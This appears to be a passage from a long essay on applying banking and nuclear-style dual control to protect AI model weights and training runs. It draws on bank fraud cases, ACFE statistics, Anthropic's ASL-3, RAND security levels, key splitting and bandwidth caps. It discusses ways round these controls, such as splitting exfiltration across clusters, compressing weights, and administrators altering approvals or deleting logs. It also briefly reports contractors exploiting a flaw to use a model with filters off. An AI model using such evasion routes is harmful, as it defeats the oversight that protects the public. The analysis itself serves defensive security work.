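US bank examiners expect to find these divisions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. *Internal Control*, the OCC's 2001 handbook for examiners, says that controls typically limit people's authority, safeguard access to records and assets, separate and rotate duties, and provide for both regular and unscheduled reviews. It adds that even well-trained people with good intentions can become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused".

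Examiners also want bank employees to take long, uninterrupted leave, because many frauds require the embezzler to keep altering records and answering questions. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025), which dates back to 1996, people in sensitive jobs such as trading and wire transfers should be away for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence has to be long enough for all pending transactions to clear. During that time, the bank must cut off the employee's remote access, stop colleagues from carrying out the employee's instructions, and have someone else do the daily work. Banks can rotate people between jobs instead.

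The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation recommends the same two weeks for all officers and employees, according to its examiners' manual, as quoted on BankersOnline, a site for bank staff.

Mandatory leave would do little against someone who copies model weights, since the copy needs no further work once it is made. It could expose an employee who has spent months using a company's models for a private purpose or suppressing the alerts this triggers. The company would also have to pause any AI agents working under that employee's account, since they could otherwise keep acting for the employee during the leave.

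The main US law on financial controls at publicly traded companies is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on this. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports personally. They must also confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by people with an important role in those controls. An executive who willfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

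The act doesn't say how many people must approve a payment, but a company that let one employee both make payments and record them would struggle to pass the audit. The act covers only controls that affect the financial statements. Copying an AI company's model weights wouldn't immediately change its accounts, so auditors working under the act have little reason to test who can copy a model.

### One man on both sides of the trade

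Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British banking group more than 230 years old. He controlled both the front office, which made the trades, and the back office, which settled and recorded them. He was authorized to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, and his managers regarded this trading as low-risk. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarizes the official British inquiry, which found that for more than two years Leeson made unauthorized bets on Japanese share and bond prices, falsified the details and hid the losses in secret accounts.

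At the end of 1994, Barings had hidden losses of a little over £200 million, which it might have survived. By February 27, 1995, the day after the group went into administration, the losses had reached £827 million. Closing out the remaining positions brought them to £927 million, a quarter of which came on a single day. The group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

Barings had several chances to stop Leeson earlier. An internal audit in August 1994 identified many of the weaknesses in the Singapore office, but management acted on its recommendations too slowly or not at all. Managers didn't ask how a supposedly low-risk activity could at one point bring in more than 60 percent of the group's worldwide derivatives revenue. They also kept sending money to Singapore, and by the end the total was twice the group's capital. Leeson reported to several managers on paper, but none of them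 took responsibility for supervising him.

Segregation of duties would have made it much harder for Leeson to conceal his unauthorized trades, because an independent back office would have seen them. An AI company would repeat the mistake if the engineers who run the servers holding its model weights could also edit the logs of who had read them.

### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

In February 2016, intruders stole $81 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes a criminal complaint alleging that a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government got into the bank's network with deceptive emails, reached the terminals connected to SWIFT and sent "fraudulently authenticated"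 payment messages. According to ISACA, the intruders used employees' credentials.

The thieves sent 35 instructions to transfer nearly $1 billion. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that the New York Fed at first rejected them all, but the thieves corrected the formatting and resent them the same day. The Fed then blocked 30 and paid five, worth $101 million. One payment of $20 million was later reversed because of a misspelling.

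The New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) described the payment instructions as "fully authenticated" by SWIFT. This was true, but authentication showed only that the messages came from Bangladesh Bank's system with valid credentials, not that anyone at the bank had decided to send them. A second approval inside the bank would not have helped if the intruders could also log in as the second approver. In that case, stolen credentials would be a common cause of failure for both approvals.

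The New York Fed was well placed to provide an independent check, but according to Fortune (2016), its reviews of payment requests mostly looked for money laundering and sanctions breaches, and it held its clients and SWIFT primarily responsible for preventing unauthorized transfers. Its staff did ask Bangladesh Bank about the purpose of the payments on the day of the requests and again the next day. They had flagged the 30 blocked payments for review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent, so a check designed mainly for another purpose saved most of the money.

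A phone call to a known official in Dhaka would probably have worked better than any check on the messages themselves, because the intruders didn't control the official's phone. However, the caller would have had to reach someone on a Friday, which is part of the weekend in Bangladesh. An AI company faces the same problem when it requests both approvals through the same login system.

### Approvers who saw the same screen

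In August 2020, Citibank, which administered a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Its software could do this only by processing the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it, with the principal going to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank. Staff had to change three fields on the screen to send the principal there, but they changed only one. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, which staff expected because they were paying interest, but the warning didn't include the amount.

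Three people in turn entered, checked and approved an interest payment for Citibank. The bank then wired the lenders about $894 million of its own money on top of the interest, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. All three had the same mistaken belief about how the software worked, and nothing on the screen contradicted it. At a well-run company, the checker approves the instruction that the software will carry out, but here the screen did not show a crucial part of that instruction.

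Citibank noticed the next day, asked for the money back, and recovered about $385 million. A trial court let the other lenders keep the roughly $500 million they still held, but an appeals court ruled in September 2022 that Citibank was entitled to recover it, as the law firm Choate reports. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case, lists settlements with all ten lenders that December, more than two years after the mistake.

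In April 2024 the same banking group credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reports that a sanctions filter had stopped four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official checked the entry and also missed the error.

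A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment. The balances showed the payment's effect, while the official who approved it had only the entry to check. The crew at Barksdale similarly found the nuclear warheads by looking at the missiles rather than the paperwork.

No money left the bank, and Citi told Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, that it could not have executed a payment that large and that its preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. This is plausible, but a limit that stops $81 trillion may let through $900 million, an ordinary sum for a bank that administers large corporate loans.

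Gandel and Franklin also saw an internal report that counted ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citi in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Former regulators told them that errors of this size were unusual for a US bank. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can compare them properly. In a nuclear no-lone zone, by contrast, staff must report even an opportunity for one person to tamper with a critical component.

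### What fraud surveys show about collusion

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud went on for 12 months before anyone detected it. In almost half the cases, two or more people acted together.

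| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

If dual control works well against individuals, we would expect collusion to account for a high share of the frauds that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempt 100 frauds, 90 of them alone and 10 in groups, and that dual control stops nine in ten of the lone attempts and none of the others. Then 9 lone frauds and 10 group frauds succeed. Collusion accounts for 53 percent of these successful frauds, but dual control stopped 81 of the 100 attempts, so it failed 19 percent of the time, not half.

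The larger losses are also hard to interpret. ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get around controls together, but large thefts may simply need or attract more people.

Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and 55 percent of those tips came from employees. Internal audit came next, at 15 percent, while account reconciliation exposed about 5 percent and external audits about 2 percent. The figure for reconciliation may be low partly because it deters theft, since few people would attempt a theft that the next day's comparison would reveal. Like the cheating at Malmstrom, the figure for tips suggests that detecting misconduct depends heavily on whether colleagues speak up.

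Seniority made fraud more damaging. Owners and executives committed only 16 percent of the frauds, but they caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees, and their frauds lasted 23 months, compared with 8. In 19 percent of all cases, the main weakness was that someone had overridden an existing control. An AI company that applied dual control only to its engineers would leave out the senior staff who could do the most harm.

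These figures cover only the largest fraud each examiner had investigated since January 2024, and ACFE accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample leaves out undiscovered frauds, attempts that controls prevented, honest mistakes like Citibank's, and thefts by outsiders like the one at Bangladesh Bank. Nobody can use the survey to calculate how often dual control works without knowing how many honest transactions and failed attempts there were.

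It also cannot establish that a particular control reduces losses. Organizations that rotated jobs or required leave had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those that did neither. But only 27 percent of the organizations had such a policy, and they may have been better run in other ways. Some of the figures conflict. The median loss for frauds detected through law enforcement is $890,000 in one table and $500,000 in another.

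### What is left when nobody can reverse the loss

Finance can tolerate a fairly high rate of error because banks can reverse many of their mistakes. Citi undid the $81 trillion credit within hours. Losses to thieves are harder to reverse. ACFE found that 56 percent of organizations recovered nothing and only 15 percent recovered everything. Stolen cryptocurrency is harder still to recover, because no bank can recall a transfer once the network has confirmed it. Reuters' *Binance sees spike in withdrawals as exchange returns online after $6.3 billion* (2026) reported on the aftermath of a cryptocurrency exchange theft nearly eighty times as large as the Bangladesh Bank theft. The theft of model weights is even harder to reverse, because a thief who returned them could keep a copy.

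Reconciliation works on money because a stolen dollar is missing from somebody's account. Copying a model removes nothing, so an AI company would have to compare a log of every read of the weights with a list of authorized reasons for reading them. That could identify the thief and prevent a second theft, but it would not undo the first. Reconciliation is more useful against tampering, because a company can compare its weights with a trusted record and restore the correct version, though this won't reverse any irreversible harm the altered model has already done.

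Limits by amount work best, because they apply before the loss. They need a number that roughly tracks the harm, which for a payment is the sum being paid. To guard against the theft of model weights, a company could limit how much data leaves its servers, since the largest models are very large files. Model use has no comparable number, because one short question may be more dangerous than a million long ones, so a company would have to base its tiers on something else.

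Personal liability may also deter people before anything goes wrong. Nuclear custodians face punishment too, including court-martial, but Sarbanes-Oxley goes further by making the most senior executives answer for the state of the controls. Gandel and Franklin report that the Revlon payment led to large fines and the ousting of Citigroup's chief executive, Michael Corbat. Executives who commit fraud themselves often fare better. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 75 percent of ordinary employees who had committed fraud but only 52 percent of owners and executives, and 12 percent of owners and executives received no internal punishment.

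Liability does much less to deter people beyond the reach of the courts. A report in the criminal case over the Bangladesh Bank theft was postponed for the hundredth time more than ten years after the money disappeared (bdnews24.com, 2026).

A bank also has a strong incentive to maintain its controls because much of the money it could lose is its own. If someone used a stolen AI model to attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on people outside the AI company. A company that set its approval limits according to its own expected losses would therefore make them too loose. Governments regulate banks' controls because a bank's failure harms its customers and other banks, and the harm from a stolen model could spread much further.

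## Multi-party authorization for access to model weights

AI companies have also begun to adopt dual control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) that securing advanced AI requires "two-party control". It cited as examples vaults that open only for two people with two keys, and the reviews that companies carry out under Sarbanes-Oxley. The more general term is multi-party authorization, in which a computer system acts only after a set number of authorized people approve. Anthropic wanted such controls on every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. They are especially important for the weights, because someone who copies the weights once never needs access again.

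### One request, step by step

Suppose that a stored copy of a model won't load, and an engineer has to open the file to find out why. Under multi-party authorization, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The engineer starts with no access, because nobody has standing permission to open the weights.
2. The engineer requests access, confirms their identity with a physical security key, and explains why the job requires it.
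3. A colleague reads the request and approves or refuses it. The system doesn't let the engineer approve their own request.
4. The system grants the narrowest permission that will do the job, for a limited time.
5. The permission expires automatically, even if the engineer forgets about it.
6. A log records the request, the approver and what the engineer did.

Much of the benefit comes from removing standing access. Suppose 50 engineers occasionally need to open the weights. If they all had permanent access, an intruder who stole any one of their accounts could open the weights at any hour. If each has access for only two hours a month, an average of 0.14 accounts (50 × 2 ÷ 730) can open the weights at any moment, so most of the time a single stolen account is not enough. The log also becomes easier to check, because any access without a matching approval is suspicious.

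As with other software approvals, the colleague sees only a description of the work. A company can at least keep requests rare enough for colleagues to read them properly. The research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, notes that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the full file. Researchers can work through software that runs the model but makes copying it difficult.

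### What the companies say they do

Anthropic's public Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which has been revised several times, ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for the next level of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included multi-party authorization for access to model weights. It also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders.

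Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, and it could not rule out that Opus 4 was such a model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. One requires any employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission expires after a limited time.

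Anthropic doesn't disclose how long a permission lasts, how the system chooses the approver, or whether the approver has to understand the work. Those details determine whether the control is closer to a nuclear two-person rule or to a manager's routine sign-off. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so some remained in 2025.

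OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to storage containing sensitive research weights required approval from more than one person. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach, using a scale that RAND developed. These levels are targets, so they reveal less than OpenAI's statement does about who can open the weights today.

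### The insiders ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. But the month it activated the safeguards, it amended a footnote in its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

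The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it is defined by access, not skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. Every employee who can file a request under the two-party system is therefore a sophisticated insider and falls outside the threats ASL-3 is meant to stop.

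The control still has some use against those employees, since each of them needs a colleague's approval. But the benefit Anthropic claims is that an intruder who compromises one account is less likely to reach the weights. The nuclear two-person rule, by contrast, exists mainly to restrain certified people who are already within reach of a weapon.

The definition also led to a dispute about cloud providers. Anthropic runs its models in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, some of which compete with it. In November 2025 a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and a team backed by executives at one of these providers could get physical access to the machines that run Claude. The critic thought that a competent team could then extract the weights, and that nobody reading the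 policy would take "insiders" to include another company's staff.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and has made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee first argued that the amended footnote put this threat out of scope, because insiders could include people at partner companies. He later said he had meant people with authorized access to the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems that process the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against partner employees who could reach the machines but were not authorized to access the weights, though he said the judgment was not his to make.

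The technical question was also unresolved. A commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its cloud servers so that its staff cannot read customers' data, and that being physically near a server is different from being logged in to it. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections.

Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, but outsiders can't check how well these work. They can more easily assess the policy's wording, which leaves unclear whether data center staff count as insiders. If they do, ASL-3 commits Anthropic to much less than most readers would assume, and if they don't, Anthropic has to be able to stop them. A nuclear custodian would have to settle this before handing over a weapon, because the rules specify who may be near it.

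Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company still applies the ASL-3 measures to its models, and its security must now cover insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, including chief executives.

### Splitting a key

Someone who controls the software that enforces an approval rule can change the rule. If the weights are encrypted, a company can get stronger protection by splitting the key. In a 2-of-3 scheme, three people each hold a share of the key. Any two can reconstruct it, but one alone learns nothing about it.

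Suppose that the key is the number 5. A computer picks a random slope, in this case 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. The three shares are points on the line:

- f(1) = 5 + 3 = 8
- f(2) = 5 + 6 = 11
- f(3) = 5 + 9 = 14

The key is the value of the line at zero, and any two points are enough to find it. The holders of the first and third shares can work out that the slope is (14 − 8) ÷ (3 − 1) = 3, and that the key is 8 − 3 = 5. The other two pairs get the same answer.

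Someone who knows only that f(1) = 8 can't narrow down the key. If the key were 0, the slope would be 8. If the key were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8. Every key from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope, so all 17 remain equally likely. The scheme uses remainders because, with ordinary addition and a slope that can't be negative, the holder would know that the key was no larger than 8.

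Real keys are far too large to guess, but the method is the same. To require three people instead of two, the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. The company can still recover the key if one holder is ill or loses a share, so the spare share helps with the "always" half of the always/never problem.

When a key is split into shares, whoever operates the computer that combines them could keep the complete key. Threshold cryptography avoids this by having each holder's device do part of the calculation, so the whole key never exists in one place. But a company can't gather two people every time a server loads a model, so split keys are better suited to rare events, such as opening a backup copy or changing who may approve requests.

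### Decrypted weights and administrators

Approvals and split keys do not protect weights once a server has decrypted them, and the software that answers customers' questions needs the decrypted weights in memory all day. Someone who controls that server may be able to copy the weights without requesting access.

The most promising remedy is confidential computing, in which hardware protects data from the machine's own operators while processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to decrypt weights only inside the chip and to deny the host computer access. They found that commercial chips fell short of this as of March 2026. For example, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a separate processor, and manufacturers didn't claim to protect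 against physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several individually approved operations in a way that leaks the weights.

Administrators of the approval system might also be able to undermine it by adding a second account as an approver, extending a permission from two hours to two months, or deleting the log afterward. A company can also require two people for changes to the approval system and send the logs to a team that the administrators don't control. For its fourth security level, RAND recommends protecting the logs in hardware.

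Emergency access is another way around the control, since someone has to be able to fix a failure when no approver is available. For its highest security level, RAND rules out any alternative way to recover a key. A company that followed this advice and lost its key would also lose that copy of the model, much as the safety wire in the W47 could disable the warhead it protected.

### Making theft slow

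Because the files are so large, a company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data may leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, copying it out takes:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

At 100 megabytes per second, copying the weights would take less than six hours. A limit on transfer speed applies regardless of who the thief is or whether a colleague approved the transfer. Like a permissive action link (PAL), it is meant to delay the thief long enough for someone to respond.

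Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind as part of ASL-3 and expects to lower them until stealing the weights undetected is very difficult, even for an attacker who has already compromised much of the company's network. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect intrusions.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some considered it an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are plausible because the measure's effect depends on how much data a company must send out. If a typical answer to a customer is 3 kilobytes of text, a limit of 1 megabyte per second allows about 29 million answers a day. That would be ample for an internal research model but far too little for a popular chatbot.

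If a company gave each of 100 server clusters its own limit of 1 megabyte per second, a thief who controlled all of them could take a different hundredth of the file from each and have the whole model in less than six hours. A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, which would cut a 23-day transfer to about six days. The limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so it has to be combined with physical security.

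### RAND's security levels

RAND's scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably withstand. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; security keys; monitoring of copies |
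| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorization; interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

Despite the similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are not equivalent. SL3 is supposed to stop a disgruntled employee, including one who has access to the weights. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company that stops at SL2.

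RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Five approvals through one login system would count as a single layer. Strong protection in one place cannot make up for a gap elsewhere, because a thief will take a copy of the weights from a poorly protected server however well the company guards its main copy.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better interfaces could ease this disagreement, because people who can only use a model through restricted software are less dangerous than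 people who can read the weights file.

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and that achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Bandwidth limits and approvals are much less effective at protecting the methods used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these methods. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Stealing such methods could therefore save years of work.

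Unlike weights, a valuable idea may be short enough to explain in a phone call. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. A company can't require a second person's approval for what employees remember. Its internal AI tools may also reveal a secret to employees who shouldn't have it, if the tools can search code that those employees can't.

The main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people know everything. At the second of five levels, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments and threshold cryptography. At the fourth, access to the most sensitive insights requires two people or a team, and employees must take vacations and rotate duties, as bank staff do. The fifth could involve travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, and nobody could belong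 to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

Nuclear custodians also separate knowledge from access, for example by keeping people with Sigma 14 information away from weapons. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so strict compartments would slow the work that the company wants to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods. Competitors could then still learn a great deal from a departing employee.

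### The draft SL5 standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, whose vetting scheme was described earlier, is the most detailed public plan for guarding weights like weapons. The security chiefs of OpenAI, a deputy from Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to it, though none necessarily endorses all of it. It is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

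The weights would be stored in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Staff would train, fine-tune and run the model inside an enclave. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, and nobody could type in commands and experiment freely. Staff would do other research in the larger network, where they could send questions to the model but not read its weights.

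Several controls would apply to anyone who wanted to get the weights out:

- **Dual authorization.** Sensitive operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from a custodian with the highest level of vetting. A company can enforce this through approval software or split keys.
- **Two-person integrity.** Two authorized people must be present at all times in the secure areas that house the network. Anyone without the highest vetting needs a continuous escort.
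- **A bandwidth cap in hardware.** The cap holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft.
- **Different suppliers.** Links between sites pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that one manufacturer's flaw can't expose the data.

The last of these deals directly with common-cause failure. Two-person integrity is closer to the nuclear rule than anything Anthropic described in 2025, but the draft doesn't require each person to understand the other's task.

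The cap would also hinder companies that train models across several sites, because those sites exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible. They haven't decided what the limit should be, or whether long-distance links can ever be safe from a capable state. Suitable chips also may not be available in time.

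The company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify that its facilities meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification would provide meaningful assurance. The US Air Force's lenient inspections of its own units after the Minot flight suggest that it might not.

### Why copying weakens the nuclear comparison

All of these measures are meant to give a file the protection that a warhead gets partly from being a physical object. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the company has to detect the copying itself and can't rely on noticing that something is missing.

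Delaying a thief is also less useful for protecting a model than a warhead, which custodians may still recover after a theft. With weights, they can respond only until the last part of the file leaves the building. RAND cites past leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, and considers at least one of these models to have been among the leading models of its day.

Decrypted weights have no equivalent of the permissive action link (PAL) that may lock a stolen warhead. RAND notes that to use them, a thief needs little more than computing power and the model's design, which the weights may reveal. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but in 2024 running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

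Keeping legitimate copies of a model at more sites also increases the risk of theft. Suppose that a company keeps a model at 30 sites, and that each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of having its copy stolen in a year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 percent. An arsenal spread over 30 sites with the same risk at each would be as likely to lose a weapon, but the thief would have only a small part of the arsenal. Stealing one copy of a model gives the thief the whole model, so reducing the number of sites may do more good than adding another approver at each.

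Requiring approval to access the weights doesn't restrain someone who can use the model without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview outside their assigned work.

### What the control is worth when open models are close behind

The best downloadable models trail the best closed models by months. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. Much the same is true once someone else publishes an equally capable model. This sharply limits what a company gains by guarding its weights, and it is another difference from warheads, which remain dangerous for decades.

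Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an equally capable open model appears six months after the release. Someone who steals the weights on the first day gains a nine-month lead over people who wait for the open model, but a thief eight months later gains only one month. Controls on weights are therefore most valuable when a model is new, which is also when researchers most want easy access to it. A company could reasonably relax the controls as open models catch up.

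Nine months can still matter a great deal. Software developers could use the time to fix weaknesses that the model would help attackers exploit, and governments could prepare for other kinds of misuse. A state that stole a model capable of automating AI research might use it to build a better one before an open equivalent appeared. Open models may also match a closed model on average but remain well behind it in a particular dangerous skill.

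The benefit of one company's controls also depends on its competitors' security. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies have equally capable models and that each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights before open models catch up. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 41 percent. If one company reduces its own risk to 1 percent, the overall chance falls only to 35 percent. If all five do so, it falls to about 5 percent. A single company may have good commercial reasons to protect its weights, but most of the public benefit comes when all the leading developers protect theirs.

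## Requiring several approvals for training runs and changes to a model

Strict control over who can access a model's weights is of limited use if someone tampered with the model before it was finished, because the company would then be protecting and using the altered model. Requiring a second approval during training could make tampering harder. It could also let someone refuse a run that the company's leaders want but that would produce a model too dangerous to build.

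The right approver depends on what the approval is for. A colleague who understands the code may notice tampering but can't overrule the chief executive on whether to train the model.

### What would someone be approving?

Training a model takes many steps, whereas the release of a nuclear weapon is a single event that one order authorizes. Researchers first run thousands of small experiments to learn which methods work. During pretraining, the long first stage of the main run, the software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The company then fine-tunes the model and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Staff may keep changing the model for months.

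Software that saves a checkpoint every hour for 60 days produces 1,440 of them, too many for anyone to examine properly. A company would have to pick a few points where a second approval is worth the delay.

| Approval point | What the second person examines | What one insider could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving computing power | The job's purpose, size and owner | Train a private model on the company's chips |
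| Training code and data | Every change since the last approved version | Insert a hidden behavior |
| Start of the run | Whether the code, data and settings match the plan | Swap in different data at the last moment |
| Continuation | Test results from recent checkpoints, and any new changes | Alter the run after the first approval |
| Fine-tuning | The examples, the rewards and the model they will change | Remove safeguards cheaply |
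| Release for internal use | Test results, and the access the model will have | Put an untested model to work across the company |

Unlike weights, computing time can't be copied, so a company can reconcile it much as a bank reconciles money. A company with 40,000 chips has 960,000 chip-hours a day to account for. A secret pretraining run would leave a large gap in that total, but fine-tuning would not. If 7 percent of the chips are idle, an insider who could disguise a job as idle time would have 67,200 chip-hours a day to use.

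The changes that take the least computing power can be the hardest to notice, and an approval rule based only on the size of a computing job would miss them. A company could let researchers experiment freely on small models but require a second approval for any change to the weights of a model that many people use.

Stopping a training run is much easier than stopping work on a half-dismantled weapon, because the software saves a checkpoint and can resume from it later. At $2 per chip-hour, 40,000 idle chips would cost about $1.9 million a day, but the company can usually use them for other work. It could reasonably have runs stop by default at certain points and continue only if someone approves.

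Those points could depend on growth in "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in algorithms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety policy required retesting at every twofold increase, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would trigger six, three and two rounds of testing, respectively.

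Release for internal use deserves its own approval because companies use their most capable models internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposes a board to oversee these decisions and a team to enforce the rules. Before anyone uses the model, the company would test whether it covertly pursues goals of its own. The paper also reviews more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and finds that most use "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. Regulators may therefore already have some authority over internal use, depending on how courts read the word.

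### Tying the approved plan to what ran

An approval is worth little if the engineer can then run something else. Software companies prevent this with signed code and provenance records, which show where a file came from and what produced it. For a training run, the process could work like this:

1. A researcher proposes a change to the code or data, and a second person reviews it.
2. The system calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. The system then signs the list of hashes with a secret key.
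3. Before the run starts, the machines calculate the hashes again and refuse to load any file that doesn't match the signed list.
4. Each checkpoint gets a signed record of the code, data and earlier checkpoint that produced it.
5. Before anyone can use the finished model, the software that runs it checks for an unbroken chain of records back to approved files.

In 2023 Anthropic recommended two existing software standards for this purpose, the Secure Software Development Framework and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Together they would create a chain of custody linking a deployed model to the company that developed it. Anthropic argued that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to doing the same with software.

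The comparison is fair for the record-keeping but weaker for the review itself. A programmer can work out much of what a program will do by reading its source code. A reviewer of a training run can read the code and some of the data, but what the model learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

The records are also harder to verify. An outsider can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source and comparing the two copies. Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, and tiny rounding differences between chips would probably keep the copies from matching exactly. A company could instead have an auditor repeat a random sample of the run and look for large differences. If a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, repeating ten of them would cost about 1 percent as much as the original run. If someone tampered with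 50 intervals, the auditor would have a 40 percent chance of repeating at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If someone tampered with only one, the chance would be 1 percent.

Whoever controls the signing key could approve a false record, so the company would have to protect the key as carefully as the weights, perhaps by splitting it.

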